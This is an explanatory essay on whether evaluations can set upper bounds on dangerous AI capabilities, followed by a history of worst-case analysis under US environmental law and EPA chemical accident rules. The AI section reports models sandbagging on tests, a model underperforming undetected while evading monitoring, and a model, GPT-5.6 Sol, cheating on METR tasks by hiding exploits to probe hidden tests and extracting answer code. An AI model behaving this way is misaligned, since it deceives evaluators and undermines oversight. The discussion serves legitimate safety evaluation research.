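A developer can support the premise about effort by comparing its testers' resources with the attacker's. For the ransomware group in the hospital example, the developer could list its testers' experience and hours, the number of attempts they made, and any advantage they had over the group, such as access to a helpful-only model. The same list is less convincing when the attacker is a state, which may have a private database of software flaws to fine-tune on.

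*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states that success at a proxy task must be necessary for success at the real task. If the model could reach the real goal another way, failing the proxy is little evidence that it would fail at the real task. Suppose all forty simulated networks require the model to exploit a software flaw. A model that is bad at this but good at writing emails might still get the group into a hospital's network by tricking an employee into running a program.

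The template supports its proxy tasks with expert judgement and baseline experiments, in which people of known skill attempt the same tasks. Its example threshold is the point at which a model lets a technical non-expert perform like a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up. The baselines are uncertain because volunteers may not try as hard as real criminals. A developer eager to release a model also has an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly.

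Evaluators can read transcripts for evidence that the remaining failures are real. METR, for example, sorted 152 of GPT-4o's failed runs into real failures, spurious ones and tradeoffs. The template asks evaluators to keep improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. But returns also diminish when a team runs out of ideas, so it helps to have a second team try.

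The premise about training is the most complicated. Redwood Research describes two ways to defend it, depending on whether evaluators prompted a helpful-only model or fine-tuned the model on the dangerous task.

A developer using a helpful-only model lists the ways the model might underperform and argues that helpful-only training removes most of them. A general reluctance to help with harmful tasks would show up often during that training, so a few dangerous examples should be enough to remove it. Sandbagging on only the most important tests might never show up, so the developer needs separate evidence that it is unlikely. Redwood Research suggests three kinds: evidence that the model is unable to work out how to sandbag, scores that follow the trend set by earlier models, and the usual pattern of doing well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones. Sandbagging on a few tasks would leave a noticeable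 dip in the model's scores, and ordinary training would probably remove sandbagging that affected many tasks.

Redwood Research thought that the models of the time could barely reason about sandbagging. This is less reassuring for a 2026 model, because OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

To set an upper bound by fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task, the developer has to show that any underperformance in the test would also appear in the training examples, that the training penalises it, and that the penalty removes it. Suppose the developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for the test. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, in which case the training never penalised the underperformance.

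Training may also fail to penalise a weak answer. Human graders can't mark an answer down if they can't tell that the model could have done better. A model that learns from human demonstrations may copy a method that suits people but not models. The two worked differently on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid trying its best strategies, so training would never reward them. Redwood Research thinks people could often prevent this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does.

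If the training does penalise underperformance, there is some reason to expect it to work, because "do not hold back" is a simple rule that a model should learn from few examples. Researchers have recovered hidden abilities in password-locked models, which supports this at least for artificial cases.

No test can show what will happen after it, so the evidence that conditions will stay fixed is mostly about the developer, including how well it protects the weights, how often it repeats its tests, and whether it would withdraw a model if a later test gave a worse result.

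*Safety case template for frontier AI* treats each claim as true or false but suggests that later versions could attach probabilities. The more premises an argument has, the less likely they are all to be true. If each of the five premises is 90% likely to be true, independently of the others, the probability that all five are true and the argument works is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 95% each, it is 77%. The probability that the actors fail is higher, because they may find nothing the evaluators missed even if a premise is false.

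### The case against any upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations "cannot establish upper bounds on AI system capabilities". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They accept that an evaluation can show what a model can do, but deny that it can show what a model is unable to do, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the model's best performance. More training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could always turn a failure into a success, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo in Project Naptime.

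They add that a model can learn during the task itself. Suppose a model fails a test because it can do only four of the five steps in an attack. On a real network, it might find the administrators' manual, read how the backup system works, and complete the last step. Even a model that narrowly fails every step might learn enough from what it reads to succeed.

Fine-tuning does not fully answer this objection because it needs examples. Evaluators can train a model on known types of software flaw, but not on a type that no human has discovered. They might also fail to think of a dangerous use and so never test for it.

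Barnett and Thiergart concede that when the danger comes from people misusing a model, evaluators only need to find what those people could find, not everything the model could do. An evaluation could therefore assess misuse in principle, if the evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities and the attackers can't get the weights. They also allow that a sophisticated attacker may not bother with a model that doesn't exceed human ability, unless automation makes an attack much cheaper or larger.

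They doubt that current evaluations meet these conditions. They think evaluators are very likely to overlook important routes to harm or to under-elicit capabilities, and that determined states could probably steal the weights of frontier models. A developer also can't easily judge how well a state would elicit a model's capabilities, because the state keeps its own abilities secret.

Matching an attacker's effort does not help when the model acts on its own. A misaligned model (one whose aims conflict with its developer's) might use an ability that no human had managed to draw out, so evaluators would have to find nearly everything the model can do.

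Barnett and Thiergart therefore disagree with the template and Redwood Research less than their headline claim suggests. In all three accounts, evaluators who outdo a particular attacker at elicitation could learn something about what that attacker can achieve. The main dispute is whether evaluators can outdo the attacker in practice and show that they have.

The claim that elicitation cannot set an upper bound is convincing for a model's best performance over every possible set-up, because no finite test can exclude a method that nobody has tried. But this does not make a failure to elicit an ability weak evidence in general. The strength of the evidence depends on the detection rate, which is how often the elicitation finds the ability in models that have it. Suppose an evaluator thinks it 50% likely that a model has a dangerous ability. If the detection rate is 90%, a failure lowers that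 probability to 9%. If the rate is 30%, the probability falls only to 41%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for the natural abilities of a frontier model.

### Objections and replies

The template and Redwood Research anticipate most of these objections. Each reply covers part of the problem.

| Objection | Reply | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers may find a better prompt, scaffold or training method | Set the threshold conservatively and repeat the tests as methods improve | How low to set it and how often to test |
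| Evaluators may miss or excuse failures that they could have fixed | Have independent experts review the transcripts | How much the developer lets them see |
| The model may be hiding the ability | Fine-tune it, and compare its scores with the trend for similar models | Whether an ability would appear gradually |
| Attackers may get the weights | Keep the weights secure | Whether the security would stop a state |
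| Attackers may use the model in an unforeseen way | Monitor its use, and restrict or withdraw it if necessary | Whether the harm would come first |

The template relies heavily on conservative thresholds to account for attackers who have better training data than the evaluators, and for companies or criminals who improve a scaffold without publishing it. If a threshold is low enough, somebody can beat the evaluators' score without reaching a dangerous one. The template doesn't explain how to determine how low the threshold must be.

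An outside evaluator's agreement with a developer can limit the independence of its review. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR therefore warns the public against relying on the evaluation as formal oversight.

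Scaling trends help if abilities grow smoothly with a model's size or training, because a model that scored far below the trend would look suspicious. According to the template, a model could start to resist fine-tuning unnoticed only after a sudden jump in ability, which the trend might reveal. But Redwood Research points out that many abilities may not follow a smooth trend, so a departure from one is weak evidence.

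Repeated tests are useful only while the developer controls the weights and can still restrict access. Even then, according to the template, a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a popular model. Outsiders therefore have to judge whether the developer would notice a bad result and whether it would act on one.

The template assumes, without evidence, that the only important sources of under-elicitation are insufficient effort by the evaluators and sandbagging by the model. Some of Redwood Research's examples don't fit either category well. For instance, a model that imitates a human's slow method isn't sandbagging, and its evaluators may have worked very hard.

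### Sixty failures in a row

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 60 times on one task, with the same prompt, tools and budget, and it fails every time. If each run is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)^60, which equals 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds on no more than about 5% of runs with this set-up. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after *n* runs with no successes is 3/*n*.

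A limit of 5% per run is not very reassuring if an actor can try many times. At that rate, an actor with 100 independent tries has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 60 failures don't exclude a rate of 5%.

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper limit per run | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 99.4% |
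| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

To show that an actor has at most a 5% chance of success, an evaluator needs about 60 failed runs for every try the actor can make. An actor with 100 tries would therefore require 6,000 runs. At $10 a run, these would cost $60,000, which a large developer can easily afford. But 6,000 runs would be infeasible if each took dozens of agents more than a day, as OpenAI's browser attack with Astra did.

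If the 60 runs are on 60 different tasks, the 5% limit applies to the average success rate over tasks of that kind, which can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose the model always succeeds on one task in 25 and never on the rest. The evaluator would have a 9% chance of seeing no successes in 60 runs. An attacker who must break into one particular hospital would then probably gain nothing from 100 tries, but if any hospital would do, 100 tries would probably be enough to find one the model can break into.

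A limit estimated from repeated runs applies only to the scaffold used in those runs. If that scaffold cuts off the scanning tool's output, as it did in some of the hospital runs, the model will fail whether it is run 60 times or 6,000, and the limit will be correct for that scaffold. Once somebody repairs the tool, the model might succeed on the first run. Repeated runs put a limit on *S(e)*, the model's expected score with one set-up *e*, but an upper bound on what an actor could achieve has to cover the largest *S(e)* among all the set-ups open to that actor.

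Testing more set-ups helps only somewhat. If an evaluator runs 20 set-ups 60 times each and sees only failures, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 9.5% per run in all 20. This limit is higher than the 5% for a single set-up because each extra set-up is another chance for bad luck to mislead the evaluator. It also doesn't cover any set-up the evaluator didn't test.

An evaluator could extend the statistics to untried set-ups by sampling teams instead of runs. Suppose a developer hires 60 teams, lets each choose its own methods for a month, and none succeeds. If the teams worked independently, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such teams would succeed in a month. This bound covers methods nobody listed in advance, but only for attackers who resemble the hired teams. At a rate of 5%, 25 out of 500 similar teams would still succeed. Hiring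 60 skilled teams would also cost far more than 60 runs.

### Estimating a safety margin

Nobody can test every set-up, so a developer can leave a safety margin between the measured score and the threshold. The margin has to cover the improvements that the developer or others might make before the next test. The developer can use past gains to choose its size.

METR (2024) tried to estimate how much a modest amount of extra elicitation could improve agents built on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, using a mixed set of moderately easy tasks. PulseAugur, a site that publishes machine-written summaries, reports that OpenAI's post-training raised the agents' performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to prompts and tools added less, and that gain could have been due to chance.

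In the hospital example, the helpful-only model solved 17 of the 40 networks (42.5%), which is 7.5 points below the threshold of 20 networks (50%). A gain of 26 points would take the model to 27 networks, well over the threshold. To leave room for such a gain, the developer would need a score of nine networks or fewer. If the developer expected only the small gains that METR got from prompts and tools, 17 might be low enough.

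How large a gain to allow for depends on who could improve the model. A developer should allow for a large gain if it plans to keep training the model before the next test or if the weights might be stolen. The 26-point figure is only one estimate, from older models on tasks that were not dangerous. Gains were larger in Project Naptime and on ARC-AGI-3, and other attempts produced none.

Another approach is to look at what people have achieved with similar models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected benchmark scores for about 5,000 post-trained models and evaluated more than 2,000 others. For each benchmark, they estimated a "capability boundary", the score that 98% of models stay at or below for a given amount of pre-training computation. They modelled it as an S-shaped curve:

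*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *βz*))

Here *z* is the base-10 logarithm of the number of operations used in pre-training. The curve rises from a floor of *y*₀ to a ceiling of *y*₀ + *L*, while *a* and *β* determine where it rises and how steeply.

For models pre-trained with 10²⁴ operations, the boundary was 54% on a set of hard competition mathematics problems (MATH Lvl 5) and 42% on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). If a developer trains a model with that much computation and measures 40% on the mathematics problems, the developer has reason to leave a margin of at least 14 points, even without knowing how other people got 54% from comparable models.

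Zhang and colleagues also tested whether such a boundary lasts. They divided the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and a broad test of knowledge called MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models at or below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The old boundaries also mostly held for models the team evaluated separately, some from as late as March 2026.

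The forecasts failed on mathematics, where more new models beat the old boundary than the method allowed for. By a separate estimate based on model size, the attainable mathematics score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while the attainable MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%. Some of these gains may have come from more or better pre-training rather than better post-training. Even so, a margin based on the early mathematics scores would have been far too small. Writing exploits probably has more in common with hard mathematics than with a test of knowledge, so a developer shouldn't assume that cyber scores will be as predictable as those on MMLU-Pro.

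A new type of training could move the boundary on any benchmark. Zhang and colleagues say this would show up when more new models than expected exceeded the old boundary. They could then fit a new one, but somebody would already have used the new method by then, so the warning would come too late for an open-weight model.

The boundary is also a high percentile rather than a maximum. By design, 2% of models exceed it, or 10 out of 500, and an attacker needs only one. Zhang and colleagues chose a percentile because unusual scores are common and would distort an estimate of the maximum. That makes sense for planning a training budget but is less suitable for ruling out a disaster. Most of these models' developers were also not trying to make them dangerous. Attackers who trained a model specifically for hacking might do much better on that task than a general boundary would suggest.

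Developers also use margins to prepare for their next models. They test for simpler "precursor" abilities and assume that these will appear well before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart note that early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies included such a buffer. They object that the gap could be smaller than expected, or that one improvement could produce both abilities at once. For example, a developer might watch for a model that can map an office network and expect a full attack to be at least a year away, but a scaffold with better memory could make both possible on the same day.

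### When METR could not set a bound

METR could not set an upper bound in two of its evaluations, for different reasons. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early models trained to reason at length before answering. Neither scored above the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". The testers had roughly ten days. In that time, small changes to the scaffold raised the scores considerably, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable at the end.

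METR lacked support for the bounding argument's premises about effort and real failures. Ten days was also well short of the month that METR's own guide suggested. METR was right not to give a bound, and this was more useful to readers than a low score without a warning.

Two government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), similarly called their test results for the later o1 model a partial assessment at one point in time. They warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe to release.

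Some later evaluations supported a firmer conclusion. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk advance over GPT-5 with respect to automating AI research and spreading copies of itself. That judgement depended on several conditions, including that the estimate was on trend and that OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture or training incentives.

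METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, but Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. In some tasks Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs.

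| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three results a robust measurement.

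Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits Sol with a long piece of software work that it never did, although finding the exploit took some skill. More runs of the same kind would not have settled the matter. METR thinks that a scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, so a better test would probably need different instructions and tighter security.

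METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models. This was a reasonable judgement, but it relied little on METR's own elicitation. Such a judgement would also be least reliable for a model that had departed from the trend, which is when an upper bound matters most.

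### The claim that survives

Elicitation cannot show that a model is unable to do a task. It can support a narrower claim that people with no more skill, access, money and time than the evaluators, using methods known at the time of the test, are unlikely to get the model past a stated score on similar tasks before a stated date. This claim holds only while the weights stay secure, and the measured score must be far enough below the stated score to allow for the improvements the developer expects before that date. The claim covers misuse by people, so the developer needs separate evidence to rule out that the model is hiding abilities and will later use them on its own.

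A conditional claim is useful only if readers can see the conditions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. These requirements would be worthwhile even without the rest of the proposal, which is to stop development if the justifications are inadequate. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, that rule could halt much of the work on frontier models.

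In the hospital example, a score of seventeen networks does not yet support the narrower claim, because the developer allowed ten attempts per network and the ransomware group might make a hundred. Suppose the developer repeats the test with a hundred attempts and the best public scaffolds, has outside experts read the failures, and the model still solves only seventeen. Suppose also that the developer has reason to expect only small gains from new prompts and tools over the next three months, and that the simulated networks are no harder than a real hospital's. The developer could then reasonably say that the group is unlikely to reach twenty before the next test, but it could not say this about a state that had stolen the weights.

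## Worst-case analysis in environmental and industrial assessment

Government agencies often have to decide on a dam, a port or a chemical plant before anyone knows how much damage it could do. In the United States, agencies, judges and legal scholars spent much of the 1980s arguing over whether an agency should have to describe the worst possible outcome in such cases, and whether anyone could identify it.

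### What an impact statement is for

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, applies to major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. These can include federal permits for private projects. Before acting, the agency has to write an environmental impact statement that describes the likely effects, any unavoidable harm and the alternatives. The agency circulates a draft and has to respond to serious criticism in the final version.

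The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) gives two reasons for requiring an environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The statement makes the agency consider the environmental effects before committing itself, and it informs the public and other governments that may have to deal with those effects. NEPA does not require a particular decision; it "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The case concerned a ski resort in a national forest. The Court said the Forest Service could have approved the resort without violating NEPA even if every mule deer in the local herd would be lost, provided the agency had first studied and disclosed the effects.

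The argument over worst-case analysis was therefore about what an agency had to find out and publish, and an agency could still go ahead after describing a terrible outcome.

### The 1978 rule

NEPA has no provision for cases where an agency can't predict the effects. In a 1973 case about a nuclear reactor programme, a federal appeals court held that the Act implicitly requires some forecasting, so an agency couldn't dismiss every question about the future as speculation. In 1977 President Carter told the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, to write regulations that would bind all federal agencies.

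The Council issued them in November 1978. One of them dealt with missing information, and the Council reprinted its text in the Federal Register (1986), the US government's official journal. An agency that found a gap in its knowledge of significant harmful effects had to take these steps:

1. Disclose the gap.
2. Obtain the missing information if it was essential to choosing among the alternatives and the overall cost was not exorbitant.
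3. If the cost was exorbitant, or if the information was important and nobody knew how to get it, weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
4. If it still wanted to proceed, add a "worst case analysis" to the statement and say how probable or improbable that case was.

The Council added the words about probability after commenters on its draft complained that the rule would draw too much attention to remote dangers. In 1981 it issued guidance asking agencies to cover a range of events, from unlikely catastrophes to more likely but less severe ones. Its example was a cooling-water plant that would suck in an unknown number of young fish. The responsible agency would have to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery.

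### A supertanker in Galveston Bay

The leading case on the rule was *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a decision by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a proposed oil port at Galveston, Texas. Galveston Bay is a nursery for fish and birds, and 98% of the state's commercial fishing industry relied on fish that spend part of their lives there. Tankers averaging 50,000 deadweight tons (a measure of how much a ship can carry) already made more than 2,000 trips a year through the bay's channels. The new port would admit supertankers of up to 320,000 tons.

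The Army Corps of Engineers, which had to approve the port, estimated how often spills would happen and modelled how the oil would spread. But its model covered only the first 24 hours of an average spill. The Corps concluded from this that any spill would have a minor effect on the bay as a whole. The trial judge noted that the model couldn't support such a broad conclusion, but upheld the statement. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted an analysis of what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo in the bay.

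On appeal, the Corps argued that such an accident was too remote to need an analysis. The Fifth Circuit rejected this because nothing in the rule exempted remote events. An agency was supposed to describe the event, state how unlikely it was, and take the low probability into account in its decision. As a hypothetical example, if supertankers made 300 visits a year for 30 years, and each visit carried a one-in-a-million chance of a total loss, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 0.9%. Readers can judge the risk far better if they know this figure as well as the damage.

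The Corps also argued that the analysis would be guesswork. Everyone agreed that no existing method could follow such a spill beyond 24 hours, but the court thought the rule was written for exactly this situation. The Corps could start from its 24-hour model and use what it knew about tides and currents to project further. The court required the projection to have a factual basis, but not to meet the standard of accuracy expected elsewhere in the statement. It also said that the Corps could still issue the permits once it had added the analysis.

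### How the rule lost support

Seven months after the decision, the Council proposed guidance that would have narrowed the rule. Agencies would have needed a worst-case analysis only for "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and effects with an extremely low probability would not have qualified. The proposal drew so much criticism that the Council withdrew it in February 1984.

Meanwhile, courts were still working out what the rule meant. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The NEPA Worst Case Analysis Regulation*, listed three questions that the cases had raised: how much uncertainty triggered the requirement, when the agency had to do the analysis, and what the worst case was.

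The third question caused the most trouble in two cases about spraying herbicides on forests in the north-west. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the chemicals, but nobody had established a safe dose. According to *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 1984 that the agencies doing the spraying had to assume in their worst-case analyses that the herbicides caused cancer, whether or not credible data supported the assumption. Only afterwards could they consider how likely it was to be true. The Bureau of Land Management, one of these agencies, had found no credible evidence that the chemicals caused cancer at any dose.

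The rule worked better for oil than for herbicides partly because a tanker can't spill more oil than it carries, which gave the Galveston analysis a natural stopping point. The herbicide analysis had no such limit, because even after the agencies assumed that the chemicals caused cancer, they still had to choose how potent to assume they were and how many people to assume were exposed. Someone could always suggest a worse combination.

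The Council asked for public views in December 1984 and received 161 responses, most of which described problems with the rule. It proposed a replacement in August 1985. Of the 184 comments on the proposal, 81 came from business and industry and 30 from public interest groups, and a majority favoured a change.

### The credible-evidence test

The Council repealed the worst-case requirement in April 1986, effective 27 May. Agencies still had to disclose gaps in their information and obtain essential information if the cost was not exorbitant. If an agency couldn't obtain the information, it now had to say so, explain why the information mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the effects using methods that scientists generally accept.

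The new rule covered only reasonably foreseeable effects. These included effects with catastrophic consequences, even if their probability was low, provided that the analysis of those effects met three conditions:

- it was "supported by credible scientific evidence";
- it was "not based on pure conjecture";
- it was "within the rule of reason".

The Council's 1985 draft had applied all three conditions to the effects themselves, but the final wording applied them to the analysis of those effects. This made the final wording somewhat better suited to accidents that have never happened. An analysis of a total cargo loss in a particular bay can rest on good evidence about ships, oil and tides, even if there is no record of such a loss there.

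The Council chose not to define "credible scientific evidence" narrowly because federal projects vary so much. It expected that agencies would often use ordinary professional methods such as literature searches and peer review. Agencies also had to report responsible opposing views supported by accepted methods, so they could not summarise only the studies they agreed with.

Courts had used an older idea, the "rule of reason", to keep NEPA's requirements within the bounds of common sense. An agency did not have to foresee the unforeseeable, but it could not refuse to write an impact statement merely because doing so involved some forecasting. The court in the 1973 reactor case likewise said that the Act called for predictions rather than prophecy, and that nobody should model an impact statement on the novels of Jules Verne or H.G. Wells.

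The Galveston accident would probably have passed this test, because the experts agreed it could happen and the court had found a sound basis for projecting its effects. The assumption that the herbicides caused cancer would probably have failed it if the Bureau was right about the evidence. The Bureau would still have had to disclose that nobody knew a safe dose and explain why this mattered.

### The Supreme Court and the mule deer

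The Ninth Circuit continued to require worst-case analyses after the repeal. It reasoned that the 1978 rule had only written down what courts already required under NEPA, so the Council could not end the requirement by repealing the rule.

One case before the Ninth Circuit concerned a ski resort planned for Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in Washington state. The largest version would have had 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers at a time. The resort would also have brought houses and traffic to the valley below, where a deer herd migrated, and the Forest Service could not say exactly how this would affect the herd. The court ruled that if the agency could not get better information, it had to analyse the worst case.

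The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in May 1989. Earlier courts had required agencies to describe environmental effects despite substantial uncertainty, but had not required them to use a worst-case analysis. The 1978 rule may well have been a permissible way to apply the Act, but it was not the only one. The Council had given good reasons for replacing it, so the Court deferred to the new rule.

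The decision did not excuse agencies from considering unlikely disasters. The Court quoted the Council's explanation that the new rule kept the duty to describe "a remote, but potentially severe impact" and based that duty on scientific opinion. Mandelker (1989), in *NEPA Alive and Well*, thought the decision mattered more for the weight it gave the Council's regulations than for what it said about impact statements.

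### The arguments for each rule

Nicholas Yost, who had led the drafting of the 1978 regulations as the Council's general counsel, attacked the proposed guidance in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (1983). He argued that a probability threshold would defeat the purpose of the rule. If a nuclear plant had a 60% chance of melting down within ten years, nobody sensible would build it and no special analysis would be needed. The analysis is useful when the catastrophe is improbable, because people are then tempted to go ahead without thinking about it. Yost pointed out that nobody builds nuclear plants in the middle of large cities, even though the plants had a good safety record, because of what an accident there could do.

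Yost also denied that the rule was a burden. Fewer than 500 federal actions a year needed an impact statement, and only a small proportion of those involved the missing-information rule. In the rule's first four years, fewer than five published court decisions dealt with worst-case analysis. This is fair evidence that the rule seldom led to litigation, but it doesn't measure how much work agencies did to avoid being sued.

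The best argument for the old rule is probably about incentives. An agency that wants to build something has little reason to look hard for bad news, and it benefits from not knowing about a danger if missing information excuses it from discussing that danger. The Fifth Circuit saw the 1978 rule as a remedy for agencies that had "cloaked themselves in ignorance". In *Worst Case Analyses*, a law review article published after the repeal, Fogleman argued that the replacement let agencies judge for themselves which evidence was credible. An agency that found none credible could simply disclose the gap and explain its relevance.

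Supporters of the new rule replied that nobody knew how to carry out the old one. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, told the Council that worst-case analysis had no discernible link to the disciplines that study uncertainty. Others pointed out that anyone could make a worst case worse by adding another variable. In the Galveston case, an opponent of the port could have added a hurricane that kept the clean-up crews away, and then a second damaged tanker.

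Masterman, a lawyer who had worked at the EPA, thought that requiring worst-case analysis could even weaken environmental protection. Officials could justifiably ignore pages of conjecture, and agencies would spend money on producing defensible worst cases instead of improving methods of risk analysis. Another worry was how a project's opponents might use the requirement. Rosenbaum (1985), in *Amending CEQ's Worst Case Analysis Rule*, observed that people often bring NEPA lawsuits over procedure when their real aim is to make the agency abandon the project.

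In the *Michigan Law Review* note *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, Weiss (1988) also supported the change. In Weiss's reading, the 1986 rule replaced worst-case analysis with a qualitative probability threshold, limiting discussion to effects that credible scientific evidence showed to be reasonably foreseeable. But Weiss doubted that the amendment alone would improve impact statements, because agencies would also have to substantially change how they prepared them.

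The phrase "threshold of probability" needs careful reading, because the 1983 proposal failed over this point. Masterman insists that an effect can be foreseeable yet very improbable, and the final 1986 rule explicitly included low-probability catastrophes. It therefore answered much of Yost's objection to the earlier proposal, but not Fogleman's. The rule set a limit where the 1978 rule had no clear one, but it left a self-interested agency to judge where that limit fell, so the test is only as strict as the agency, or the court reviewing its work, makes it.

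### What governs today

The three conditions stayed in the Council's regulations for almost forty years, through revisions in 2020 and 2024. They no longer bind federal agencies in general.

Congress amended NEPA in June 2023, through the Fiscal Responsibility Act, to require impact statements to cover the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" of a proposed action. The phrase had previously come from regulations and court decisions. The amendment also requires agencies to use reliable data, and generally limits a statement to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project. It does not define "reasonably foreseeable" or specify whether the phrase includes unlikely catastrophes.

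In January 2025 President Trump revoked Carter's order, which the Council had relied on for its power to issue binding regulations. The Council then withdrew all its NEPA regulations, effective 11 April 2025. Each agency now works from the statute, its own procedures and earlier court decisions. An agency can adopt the credible-evidence test in its procedures, but no Council regulation now requires it to.

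The Supreme Court gave agencies still more latitude in May 2025. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the government's 3,600-plus-page impact statement, partly because it did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that NEPA did not require the agency to study the effects of those separate projects and that courts must give agencies substantial deference on a statement's scope and detail.

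*Seven County* didn't settle whether an agency may leave out an accident such as the loss of a supertanker's cargo, because the case wasn't about missing information or improbable disasters. Such an accident would be an effect of the port itself rather than of a separate project. Earlier decisions also support including it. Masterman cites a 1975 appeals court ruling that an agency has to consider both the probability and the consequences of an accident, though an accident may be so improbable that it deserves almost no attention. Still, an agency that left out the accident and explained why would probably have a better chance in court today than the Corps had in 1983.

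### A worst case set by formula

The EPA defines the worst case in advance, which avoids argument over what counts as one. Its chemical accident rules (40 CFR Part 68) apply to sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. The operator must estimate how far a dangerous concentration could travel in the prescribed worst case. For most covered processes, the operator must also analyse at least one alternative scenario that is more likely.

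For a toxic gas, the two kinds of scenario differ as follows.

| Assumption | Worst case | Alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The most that any single vessel or pipe holds, allowing for administrative limits on filling | Whatever the chosen accident would release |
| Duration | 10 minutes | Whatever fits the accident |
| Weather | Wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, unless local records show that conditions are never that bad | Typical for the site |
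| Permitted mitigation | Passive only | Passive and active |

Gas disperses slowly in light wind and stable air, so a dangerous cloud travels further. Passive mitigation, such as a wall or an enclosed building, works without people, machinery or a power supply. Active mitigation includes automatic shut-off valves and water sprays. In both scenarios, the operator can count a safeguard only if it would survive the accident and still work.

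Suppose a water-treatment plant has ten containers of chlorine, each holding 2,000 pounds. The rule divides the contents of the largest vessel by ten minutes:

2,000 pounds ÷ 10 minutes = 200 pounds per minute

This is about 91 kilograms per minute. If the container is inside a building that would withstand the release, the EPA's guidance allows the operator to assume that the gas escapes at only 55% of that rate, or 110 pounds per minute. The operator then uses the prescribed weather conditions to calculate how far the gas would travel before its concentration fell to 0.0087 milligrams per litre, the level the rule sets for chlorine.

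For the alternative scenario, the operator might choose a broken connecting tube that leaks 15 pounds a minute for four minutes, until a detector closes a valve. This would release 60 pounds, compared with 2,000 in the worst case. If any accident more likely than the worst case would reach people beyond the site boundary, the operator must choose one that does, so it can't pick a trivial leak to make the plant look safe.

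The formula has advantages over the NEPA rule. Two engineers given the same plant should get the same release rate, an inspector can check it quickly, and nobody can demand that another variable be included. The alternative scenario gives the fire service something more realistic to plan for.

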